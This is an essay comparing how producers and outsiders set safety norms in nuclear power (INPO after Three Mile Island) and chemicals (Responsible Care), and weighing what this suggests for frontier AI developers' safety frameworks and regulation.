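# Who set safety norms in other industries, producers or outsiders, and what this suggests for frontier AI

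## What it means for producers or outsiders to set a safety norm

A safety norm is a rule or practice that people expect an industry's firms to follow in order to prevent harm, whether or not the law requires it. Producers can set these norms for themselves. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the companies that run American nuclear power plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which they inspect one another's plants. Outsiders can also set norms by putting pressure on producers, as American car insurers do by paying for crash tests and publishing the grades.

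A safety norm is a producer norm if the firms that make or operate the product are the main ones writing and enforcing it, as with INPO's norms for nuclear plants. An outsider norm is one that people who do not make the product, such as insurers, testers, advocates or independent researchers, either write themselves or force producers to adopt. A joint norm is one that producers, government and often labour unions agree on in a single body, as in commercial aviation. Producers include operators as well as makers, because nuclear utilities mostly bought their reactors from other firms but run them with their own staff. In AI, the company that trains a model usually runs it too.

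Safety norms overlap with technical standards and laws, but each can exist without the others. A technical standard is a written specification, such as the speed at which a test car must strike a barrier. Even a good standard is not a norm if no firm adopts it. A law is a rule that a state enforces through courts and agencies. Many safety norms go further than the law requires. If a legislature later writes one into statute, the practice stays much the same, but the penalty for ignoring it changes.

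### Four questions behind the word "set"

To say that somebody "set" a norm runs together four separate matters:

1. Who wrote the content?
2. Who supplied the evidence that the practice was needed, or that it worked?
3. Who could impose a sanction on a firm that ignored it?
4. Who paid for the writing, testing and inspecting?

Writing a workable rule takes detailed knowledge of the product, which producers usually have and outsiders often lack, so producers tend to end up writing the rules. Someone also has to show that the harm is real, and a producer who holds the accident records may prefer to keep them private. A sanction is any penalty that someone can impose on a firm for ignoring the norm, such as lost insurance, a bad public rating, the dismissal of managers or the loss of a licence. Without sanctions, the norm depends on goodwill. An inspector who depends on fees from the firms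 being inspected has a reason to go easy on them.

Different groups can write a safety norm, supply the evidence for it, enforce it and pay for it. For example, a trade association might write a safety code after university researchers publish injury figures. Insurers might then refuse to cover any firm that ignores the code, and customers might pay for the whole arrangement through higher prices. A historian could call this a producer norm because the trade association wrote it, or an outsider norm because insurers enforced it, but either label would leave out most of what happened. Many private arrangements also have a government backstop, meaning the state can punish firms or regulate them more strictly if the private norm fails. The later sections therefore answer the four questions of who wrote, informed, enforced and paid for the norm separately for each industry, and use the labels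 only as shorthand.

### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The frontier moves as models improve, but a legislature needs a fixed threshold. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a legislative proposal of June 2026, would set it at models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic) by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

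Several frontier developers publish a safety framework, which describes the dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic released the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. When it rewrote the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that the core of the original was a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a stated capability level, such as knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon, the company had to add stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In May 2025 Anthropic activated one tier of these safeguards, AI Safety Level 3, for the relevant models. The tier includes programs that screen both users' inputs and the model's answers.

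In practice, it was hard to tell whether the condition for acting had been met. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such a study ended. Its rewritten policy of February 2026 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the policy's goals are now public targets rather than hard commitments.

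A firm's policy became something like a norm and then, in part, law. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first version of Anthropic's policy. California and New York have since passed laws that require frontier developers to publish such a framework. Unlike a law, a company's own policy can be changed by the company. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post of February 2026 from inside Anthropic, stresses that the company could always revise its framework, and that the text had always allowed it to drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

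The answers to the four questions are mixed even here. Anthropic wrote the content, and the evidence came largely from its own tests. The policy was voluntary, so in 2023 outsiders could do little to penalize a breach beyond publicizing it, and the company found and reported its own lapses. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. That may well be sound engineering, but it also shows that a company enforcing its own norm can relax a requirement after missing it. Since April 2026, the policy has let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps elect its board, request an outside review of its risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. The state laws add a sanction that the company does not control, though they mainly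 require disclosure. Anthropic has borne much of the cost. On balance, this is a producer norm with an outside sanction for one part of it.

### The argument that shaping norms requires building

Anthropic has given more than one reason for building a technology that it thinks could be very dangerous. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) mainly cited research. The most serious safety problems might arise only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models, so an institution needs its own large models to study them. Influence over other companies became more prominent later. Anthropic's own review says the company hoped its September 2023 framework would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to improve their safeguards, and that such policies would become voluntary industry standards or inform legislation. Anthropic's *Making AI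 systems you can rely on*, an undated statement of company values, says the company aims to "constantly set the industry bar" for safety and drive others to do the same.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and values the company wants its models to have, makes the clearest link between selling models and shaping norms. The company published it on 21 January 2026 (Mor, Abend and colleagues, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). In it, Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the ground to developers who care less about safety. It adds that commercial success pays for frontier research and gives the company more influence over "policy issues and industry norms". In *We Must Pace the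 Frontier*, a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive Amodei (2026) describes the same strategy as a middle way between not building at all and building recklessly fast.

From these statements one can reconstruct an argument about norms alone:

1. The norms that bind an industry come from the firms that build its product.
2. Frontier AI resembles the industries in which this happened.
3. So a careful developer must build at the frontier in order to shape the norms.

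None of the statements goes quite that far. They claim that building brings *more* influence, which could be true even if insurers and testers also had plenty. The strict version is still worth testing, because the modest one leaves open whether the extra influence justifies the risk of building. In 2023 Anthropic itself warned against a scenario in which safety-motivated research speeds up the deployment of dangerous technologies. If outsiders can shape norms about as well without training a model, influence over norms is a poor reason to run that risk. The argument from research access would not be affected, since it never depended on who writes the rules.

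A norm that only willing firms follow does some good, but it does not "bind" in the sense the argument's first premise needs, because one careless firm in this industry could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks within months of Anthropic, which is real evidence that a builder's example can lead others to follow. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay critical of the strategy, points out that Meta took 17 months. The essay distinguishes pressure to be safer from a guarantee that nobody acts unsafely. It calls the gap the "adoption problem", meaning the difficulty of getting every relevant developer to adopt practices that are safe enough. It also acknowledges that, as far as its author knows, Anthropic has never claimed that competition alone would be enough.

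The opposing view is that outsiders have set norms in other industries and could do so in AI. The car insurers set norms without building cars, consumer advocates pressed for the American vehicle safety law of 1966, and independent security researchers changed how software makers deal with flaws. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even a sincere firm in that position has an interest in what the rules are, so who pays matters for AI from the start.

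The builders' best argument for building frontier models is that outsiders lack access to them, but this argument is weaker than it looks because a law can compel access. Anyone can buy a car and drive it into a wall, but nobody can buy a model that a developer has not released. Even with a released model, Anthropic argued in 2023, access through the developer's online interface is too limited for some safety research, including work on the model's internal workings. Anthropic itself proposed in 2026 that governments and industry ensure independent evaluators get sufficient access to frontier models.

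In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay that accompanied that proposal, Amodei likens today's AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, which is roughly what the second premise needs. He then asks for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that oversees civil aviation. Qualified third parties would test the most powerful models, and the government could block a release that presented unacceptable risks. Outsiders would therefore supply much of the evidence and hold the sanction, so the first premise would hardly hold for the future, whether or not it is right about the past. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risks depend on the choices of those who build AI and of the societies that govern it. He added that control of a model depends on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. A norm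 set by producers relies on developers being willing, while outsiders with a sanction can require them to do so.

### Arguing from a few famous cases

The evidence for either side comes from a handful of industries that researchers did not choose at random. Suppose thirty industries set up safety bodies run by their own firms and three of these bodies cut accidents (the figures are invented). If historians write mostly about those three, someone who reads all the published case studies will conclude that self-policing works almost every time. Historians also record great disasters, but safety codes that made no difference tend to go unstudied.

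*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and collects the methodological criticisms of this approach found in them. History offers no direct counterfactual, because nobody can rerun the years after an accident without the reform that followed it. Often there is only one case to learn from, and the surviving record may be biased.

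Industries also differ in many ways at once. Nuclear operators share a reputation, so an accident at one plant damages public trust in all of them, while a crash in one maker's car does much less harm to its rivals. The two industries also differ in the number of firms, how closely a regulator watches them, and whether an ordinary buyer can compare products. Any of these differences could explain why one kind of norm took hold in one industry and another kind elsewhere, and with only eight or so industries to compare, there are about as many explanations as cases. Hatz lists further differences that AI brings: its intangible software, its speed, the dominance of private firms where the early nuclear programmes belonged to states, and the lack of any agreement about its risks like the one that followed Hiroshima.

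The right comparison may also change. Amodei expects that the most powerful systems may come to resemble weaponizable nuclear materials more than airplanes, perhaps relatively soon. A premise about which industries AI resembles would then have to list different ones.

Hatz argues that such comparisons remain useful even when the technologies differ, because a difference can explain why a measure that succeeded elsewhere would fail for AI. The strict first premise is a claim about industries in general, so one well-documented binding norm that came from outsiders is enough to refute it. Whether outsiders could set such a norm for frontier AI is much harder to establish, and no number of successes with cars or software would settle it.

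## Nuclear operators policing one another after Three Mile Island

American nuclear power provides the best evidence for the premise that binding safety norms come from an industry's own firms. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, whose teams inspect the plants, grade them and press the weak ones to improve. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Ho Nieh, chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, who considers INPO's process far more intrusive than anything his agency does. The evidence is not clear-cut, however, because the utilities founded INPO while a presidential inquiry was investigating them, and when one utility ignored INPO for years, it took an NRC shutdown order to break the deadlock.

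### Who moved first in 1979

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open in the cooling system of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The operators made the problem worse, and part of the core melted. Too little radioactive material escaped to give local residents a detectable dose, but the reactor never ran again. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, the same valve failure had occurred eleven times elsewhere, and nobody had shared the lesson across the industry.

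Two weeks after the accident, President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. Later accounts leave it unclear whether the industry waited for the commission's report before creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Public Utilities Fortnightly's *We Need an INPO for Wildfires* (2025) mentions the commission first and then dates INPO's start to December 1979, which suggests that the utilities were following the commission's instructions. The American Academy dates INPO's creation to two weeks after the accident. Papers from 1979 suggest a date between the two.

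In April the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association, took the lead in forming an oversight committee of eight senior utility executives. A second industry committee then recommended an institute for plant operations, as Selby told an audience that autumn in *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*. Four industry groups announced the plan on 28 June. In *August 17, 1979 Meeting with Industry Representatives on Establishment of an Institute*, Mattson (1979) reported to the NRC's commissioners that the founders expected a staff of about 200 and a start by January 1980, but still had to convince some 250 utility chief executives. On 5 September Loftness (1979) sent the NRC's chairman a draft, the *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, which put the institute's yearly budget at $11 million.

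The industry announced INPO about four months before the Kemeny Commission reported at the end of October. The recommendations in the commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* refer to the "recently created" INPO as a body that might do the self-policing the commission wanted. No one had ordered the utilities to act, but they were under pressure and could expect an order. Selby, who chaired a Michigan utility and sat on INPO's board, recalled that the nuclear option was plainly "on trial, probably for its life".

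INPO's founders and the Kemeny Commission also agreed about what had gone wrong. When the founders met publicly with the NRC in March 1980, William Lee of Duke Power, INPO's first chairman, conceded that the industry had equated safety with compliance with regulation (NRC transcript, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1980). The commission likewise held that meeting the government's requirements does not guarantee safety. It wanted the industry to set and police its own standards in addition to strict federal ones.

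### Inspections, grades and a closed meeting

INPO took much of its method from the US Navy. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of the *Nautilus*, the Navy's first nuclear submarine, and had helped set up the Navy's inspection teams in the 1960s. The utilities paid for INPO through dues. In 1980 each member owed about $39,000 for joining, the same amount for each site and half that for each reactor, so a company with two reactors on one site paid roughly $117,000. By March, 54 of about 64 eligible companies had paid and none had refused.

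A team of six to eight people would spend one or two weeks at a plant. Wilkinson wanted mostly permanent INPO staff, with one or two experienced operators on loan from other utilities. The loaned operators would take home what they had learned from seeing good and bad plants. The teams examined management, procedures, training, maintenance, radiation controls, emergency plans and the physical condition of the equipment. Later teams grew to about 20 members, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*.

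The teams measured plants against INPO's "benchmarks of excellence" rather than a legal minimum. INPO drew these benchmarks from the best practice it found anywhere in the industry, so the standard would rise as the best plants improved. Practising operators therefore supplied most of the content, and INPO's staff collected it and turned it into criteria.

After a visit, INPO presented its findings to the utility's top management. It eventually gave each plant a numerical grade, and by the mid-1980s a 5 meant "marginal", the lowest category. The chief executives then met, and every plant received its grade in front of the others, Oil & Gas Journal reported. Attendance was mandatory, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). This gave chief executives good reason to read the inspection reports beforehand. Michael Morris, then chairman of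 American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors and knew less about its coal plants.

Outside that room the grades are confidential, which was not quite the original plan. Wilkinson told the NRC in 1980 that he expected evaluation results to become part of the public record. Lee corrected him at the same meeting, saying that INPO would report to the utility, which would decide whether to publish. Every utility Lee had spoken to intended to do so. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis 2015), by a former head of INPO, lists confidentiality among the reasons INPO works. Privacy makes it easier for plant staff to admit mistakes and for inspectors to be blunt. It also means that people who live near a plant cannot see its grade, and that researchers cannot independently verify much of INPO's effect.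 Stoneturn Consultants studied nuclear workers' safety for a federal commission in *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), but could not get a meeting with INPO in the eight weeks it had.

INPO also reviews accidents and near misses, so that other plants learn about problems such as a stuck valve. Much of the information comes from event reports that the law requires operators to file with the NRC. Under the 1980 plan, INPO and a sister centre for technical analysis would each read every report and either sign it off or say what other plants should learn from it. Each utility would then report what it had done in response, and INPO would check this at its next inspection. The evidence behind the norms therefore came from the operators, but partly because the government required them to report it.

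INPO comes closest to holding public power when it accredits the utilities' training programmes, which cover staff from control-room operators to maintenance technicians. The NRC relies on the results. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the agency has in effect delegated some of its regulatory authority over this training to INPO.

### The tie to insurance

The founders meant INPO to have a financial sanction from the start. In August 1979 they were exploring a scheme in which the utilities would insure one another, and Mattson reported that they expected to require participation in INPO as a condition of joining. The scheme became Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). In its 1980 form it covered the cost of replacement electricity after an accident, paying $2 million a week for a year, starting six months after the event, and then $1 million a week for a second year.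 The estimated premium was $1.7 million per reactor per year, and members would owe more if a large claim came in. One of the founders told the NRC that this possible extra bill was why he wanted his colleagues to be as good as he was.

Tying insurance to INPO membership took longer than planned. Lawyers warned that refusing insurance to a company outside INPO might break antitrust law, so the first policies did not formally require membership, although every company buying insurance was joining anyway. NEIL later made membership a condition of cover. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, insurers use INPO's ratings to set premiums, and the financial community uses them to judge utility stocks. Lee had told the NRC that he was not worried about the exact size of the penalty, since a utility that ignored INPO's recommendations would also find it harder to borrow.

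### Why one operator's shortcut matters to the rest

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, is the best-known account of INPO. The title refers to the utilities' shared reputation. After Three Mile Island, each utility understood that an accident at another company could close its own plants. Rees called the result communitarian regulation, meaning that the firms formed a community with common standards and enforced them through peer approval and disapproval.

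An example with invented figures shows why firms in this position would police one another. Suppose 50 firms run reactors, and one can save $10 million a year by skipping a precaution. Skipping it raises that firm's annual chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points. An accident would cost the firm $2 billion. It would also cost each of the other 49 firms $500 million, because the public would lose trust in reactors generally.

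- The firm's own expected loss is 0.001 × $2 billion = $2 million a year.
- The other firms' expected loss is 0.001 × 49 × $500 million = $24.5 million a year.

The firm skips the precaution because doing so gains it a net $8 million a year. The industry loses $26.5 million a year to save $10 million, so the other firms have reason to stop it. They need a sanction that costs the firm more than $8 million a year. Each of them expects to lose only $500,000 a year, too little to justify running a serious inspection programme alone, so they need to share the cost, which they can do by paying dues to a common body.

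The sums include only the firms' own losses. If an accident also did $100 billion of damage to people outside the industry, the firms would have no extra reason to prevent it unless courts, voters or regulators made them bear some of that loss. Shared reputation therefore motivates producers to police one another only to the extent that the public can hurt the whole industry.

Before 1979, sharing the costs of accidents had not been enough to make nuclear operators police one another. The Price-Anderson Act limits what operators owe the public after an accident. A 1975 amendment made every operator liable for part of the damages from a large accident at anyone's plant, up to $5 million per reactor, once ordinary insurance ran out. Three Mile Island followed four years later. At the odds in the example, a $5 million charge is an expected loss of $5,000 a year per reactor, which would hardly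 pay for one inspection visit. The amendment also didn't create a body through which operators could inspect one another. Lee suggested another reason in 1980, when he told the NRC that the utilities "now clearly understand" their interdependence. A firm that thinks an accident is nearly impossible will not spend much to prevent one at another firm's plant, whatever its legal share of the damages.

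### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows what INPO could do when a member would not listen. Rees used the case to argue that INPO's influence depended partly on the NRC's backing. INPO's own account supports his argument. INPO's president, Zack Pate, gave that account in a confidential letter to a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board on 11 January 1988. The company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

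INPO first warned the chief executive about Peach Bottom in December 1984, when its inspectors found clear evidence of declining performance and raised concerns about the plant's "culture". A year later they gave the plant a 5, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that its standards were "unacceptably low". Management was defensive. In April 1986, after an error with the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction, Pate went to Philadelphia to meet privately with the company's two top executives. Other plants had made similar errors, but Peach Bottom's operators had not been trained on them. That autumn's inspection found some improvement, and INPO improved the grade from 5 to 4.

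The NRC was pressing the company at the same time. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for repeated errors by licensed operators, and in November the agency's chairman met the chief executive privately. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The company then investigated and heard allegations that essentially all the control-room operators had been asleep or inattentive at one time or another. Some had played video games. INPO had inspected the plant three times in the preceding years, and INPO's chronology does not mention sleeping operators until its entry on the NRC's order.

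After the shutdown, the company blamed the operators, while INPO blamed the company's management. INPO told the board's committee in August 1987 that the recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC but that its improvements were unlikely to last. A panel of five advisers from the industry agreed. In September a senior NRC official called one of the advisers to complain that the plan blamed the operators, and the adviser told the company's executives. Three days later the executives presented much the same view to the NRC's commissioners, who rejected it. INPO's next inspection rated the plant 5 again. In October the company's chief executive asked INPO's team why it was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganized.

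INPO had no legal right to the company's information. In December the company refused to let INPO see the material from the internal investigation. It relented only after Pate insisted, and then let one INPO manager read the files at headquarters. Pate then bypassed the executives by sending his letter to the board's committee. Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January, commenting that it raised no new substantive issues. According to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, Austin resigned on 3 February, and the shutdown had cost the company $58 million.

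INPO found the problems more than two years before the NRC closed the plant, and it recognized before the company did that head office was at fault. But its warnings and low grades did not get the people in charge to act. They could no longer ignore INPO once a federal order was costing them money every week and INPO's verdict could influence whether the plant restarted.

INPO's toughness in private did not always produce results quickly, even at the largest operators. In 1997, when INPO had been inspecting American plants for some 17 years, another of its confidential reports became public. It concluded that Commonwealth Edison's nuclear programme, the biggest in the country, "has never run well", Nuclear Engineering International reported.

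### What the safety figures can prove

By most measures American plants run far better than they did in 1979, and no American reactor has melted down since the Three Mile Island accident that year. Ellis's slides summarise the record as "63/92" and "7/0". This seems to mean that the share of its full output that a typical plant was able to supply rose from 63 to 92 per cent, and that unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor to a median of zero. The industry's median for the first measure stayed at about 91 or 92 per cent from 2007 to 2014. Stoneturn Consultants found that the average radiation dose among plant workers who received any had fallen by more than 90 per cent since the accident.

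The rate of unplanned shutdowns is a reasonable measure of safety, because each one means that something went wrong and the safety equipment had to operate. Shutdowns are also expensive. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Much of what INPO asks for therefore pays for itself, so the improvement is weaker evidence that peers can make a firm do something that costs it money.

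Camacho describes a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that used a model to estimate INPO's own effect on the country's reactors. It found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. These results depend on assumptions about what would have happened without INPO. The data provide little basis for those assumptions because every nuclear utility joined at about the same time, leaving no non-members for comparison.

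Several other changes in the same years would have raised output and cut unplanned shutdowns even if INPO had never existed. The NRC imposed new equipment requirements after the accident and began to treat human performance as part of safety. Operators gained decades of experience with designs that had been new in the 1970s, and owners closed some of the worst plants. From the late 1990s, several states opened their electricity markets to competition, so an idle reactor cost its owner more directly. The fall in radiation doses is a little harder to attribute to market pressure, but the regulator could have contributed much to that as well.

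Critics of the self-policing story give more of the credit to the anti-nuclear movement and the NRC, with good reason. Ellis's slides list 97 cancelled plants and billions of dollars in lost capital, and the movement helped make another accident politically intolerable. But protest explains the utilities' fear better than it explains their response, since demonstrators could not tell a utility how to train a shift supervisor. The fairest reading is that public opposition and the NRC made the utilities' shared reputation worth protecting, and INPO gave them a competent way to protect it. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which proposed a similar body for offshore drilling, came to much the same view of self-policing in general, finding that it supplements government oversight but cannot replace it.

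### Davis-Besse

The near miss at Davis-Besse in Ohio counts against both the industry's own oversight and the government's. In March 2002 workers there found that boric acid leaking from the reactor's cooling water had eaten a cavity through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only the stainless-steel lining, less than half an inch thick, still held the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while INPO's teams visited the plant and the NRC inspected it.

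Shortly before the discovery, the NRC had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001. The company asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run into February. Safety and output conflicted here, whereas avoiding an unplanned shutdown serves both. A plant that postpones an inspection looks more productive until something breaks, and its peers can't judge the condition of the metal from its high output.

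Davis-Besse shows that a producer body and the government regulator behind it can both miss the same fault. INPO and the regulator both depended heavily on what the plant's own staff looked for and reported. The case does not show that INPO was useless, since nobody knows how many other cavities its visits prevented.

### Start-ups outside the club

In his 2015 talk "Why Does It Work And Why Can't It Be Replicated?", Ellis answered largely by describing the kind of firm that founded INPO. The utilities served separate regions and competed little. They ran nearly identical technology and had few trade secrets to guard from one another, and Three Mile Island had frightened them all. By contrast, many of the companies now developing reactors in the United States are start-ups with novel designs, competing for investors and customers, and most have never built a reactor.

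Camacho found that in April 2026 only one of the nine companies in the Department of Energy's pilot programme for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join as early as 2026. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework because the NRC had not settled how it would oversee very small reactors. Deep Fission and Last Energy indicated that they might join. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy replied without saying whether they planned to join, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not reply. The supplier programme had 11 members, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies.

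These figures are not evidence of a boycott, since many of the firms have only designs and no plant for INPO to inspect. Joining the supplier programme is also a smaller step than a utility's full membership. INPO developed its methods for large conventional reactors, so a company with a very small one can reasonably ask which of them apply. Still, several of the start-ups intend to own and run their reactors, which would make them operators as well as suppliers.

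Start-ups have different incentives from the utilities of 1979. In the invented example, an accident cost the careless firm $2 billion. A start-up worth $200 million can lose no more than that, so its expected loss from skipping the precaution falls from $2 million to $200,000 a year, while the other firms' expected loss stays at $24.5 million. Established utilities therefore have more reason to police a small newcomer than one another, but the newcomer has less reason to let them. Place expressed the established firms' concern when he told Camacho of the risk to the entire industry if the nuclear community does not come together.

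Insurance could close part of the gap. Insurers already refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what premium, so a start-up may need INPO's approval once it has fuel on site. Meanwhile, under direction from the White House, the NRC has been shifting resources from oversight to licensing, and Nieh has justified a plan for fewer plant inspections by pointing to the industry's own strong safety culture. But the utilities built that culture over four decades under INPO's inspections, and most of the pilot companies had yet to join even its supplier programme.

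## Producer codes with weak sanctions in chemicals and offshore oil

The American chemical industry had much the same motive as the nuclear utilities for policing itself, but its companies gave nobody the power to inspect them. In December 1984 a toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) says the accident damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and in polls people did not distinguish between companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. Jennifer Nash, who catalogued the environmental codes of American trade associations, observed that such codes appeared only in industries that the public and government saw as unsafe, untrustworthy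 or lacking self-control.

In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, adopted Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members accepted ten guiding principles and six detailed codes, which covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, customers' use of the products, and relations with neighbours. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but did not require any particular level of performance. A member had to reduce its waste and releases continually, for example, but chose its own target. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

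Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. The association's stated policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had expelled no one for breaking the code by the time King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was lenient partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another. Chief executives did put pressure on laggards at regional meetings, but they had little to go on except one another's self-assessments. INPO, which also relied on embarrassment among chief executives, had sent inspectors to the plants.

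### Who joined, and what happened to pollution

King and Lenox tested the code against plants' reports of their toxic chemical releases, which companies could not keep private. The Environmental Protection Agency has collected these reports from each sizeable plant since 1987. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and calculated whether each plant released more or less than expected for its size and industry. Their data covered 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996.

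The firms that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than others in the same lines of business, and they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left in those years. Their results therefore show no sign that the code reduced pollution, and only weak evidence that it made matters worse. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could have truthfully reported great progress and then credited the code, even though non-members were improving at least as fast.

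The joiners' poor record is an example of adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts the firms that outsiders would least want in it. A company with dirty plants expects more lawsuits and protests than a clean one, so it benefits more from the code's good reputation. Membership also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss, because the code gives the company some protection if anything goes wrong. INPO avoided adverse selection because every nuclear utility joined. King and Lenox acknowledge another possible explanation for their finding: members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

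Firms that choose to join may also differ from the rest in ways that nobody has recorded, which could bias a comparison between them. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to remove this bias by looking for influences on a firm's decision to join that had no direct effect on the plant under study. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the code now costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. The pressure has no direct effect on Dow's plant in Louisiana, so if pollution there then changes, the code is a more plausible cause.

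Using 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with equivalent plants outside the code. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase would have offset roughly four years of progress. That figure is not very secure, because their earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, put the average effect close to zero, with increases of 7 to 9 per cent in some versions of the calculation. The working paper used fewer plants and measured air pollution per employee. Even the most favourable end of its main estimate was a reduction of only 2 per cent, so neither paper supports the claim that the code cut pollution by much.

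### A different result for accidents

The same two researchers reached a much more favourable conclusion about safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69 per cent reduction. They counted accidents that killed somebody or put at least three people in hospital.

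*Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* shows how much the code's estimated effect depends on the statistical method. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 against 1.12 per 100 plants a year. The main estimate implies that without the code members would have had about 4.3, nearly four times the non-members' rate. Members did run more hazardous plants, so some adjustment is right, but this one is very large. The result was significant only at the 10 per cent level, a loose standard, and there was no significant effect on fatal accidents. A simpler method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. That would still be worth having, since Finger and Gamper-Rabindran value it at $180 million a year in avoided losses.

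A code like Responsible Care might reduce accidents but not pollution because it helps mainly where safety already saves firms money. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that accidents bring lawsuits and higher insurance costs, and that managers can prevent some of them just by being more careful. Responsible Care gave them a reason to take more care, because the chief executive had to sign the annual report. Cutting pollution usually means buying equipment or redesigning a process, and the law set no limit on several of the chemicals in the federal reports, so a firm often earned nothing by releasing less.

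### How a code can repair a reputation

Responsible Care did better at protecting companies' share prices from accidents at other companies. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) tracked the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations for five days after each of 92 accidents that killed or injured people between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their market value. The loss was about 1.1 per cent between Bhopal and the start of the code, and negligible after the code began.

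Most of the improvement was in how much accidents at member firms hurt their rivals. Before the code, an accident at one of the association's members hurt rivals more than an accident elsewhere, and this extra harm disappeared once the code was in force. But when another company had an accident, members were no better protected than non-members. A firm could therefore benefit without joining, which makes it slightly puzzling that so many joined. Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, found evidence that firms took part to sustain a programme that benefited the whole industry.

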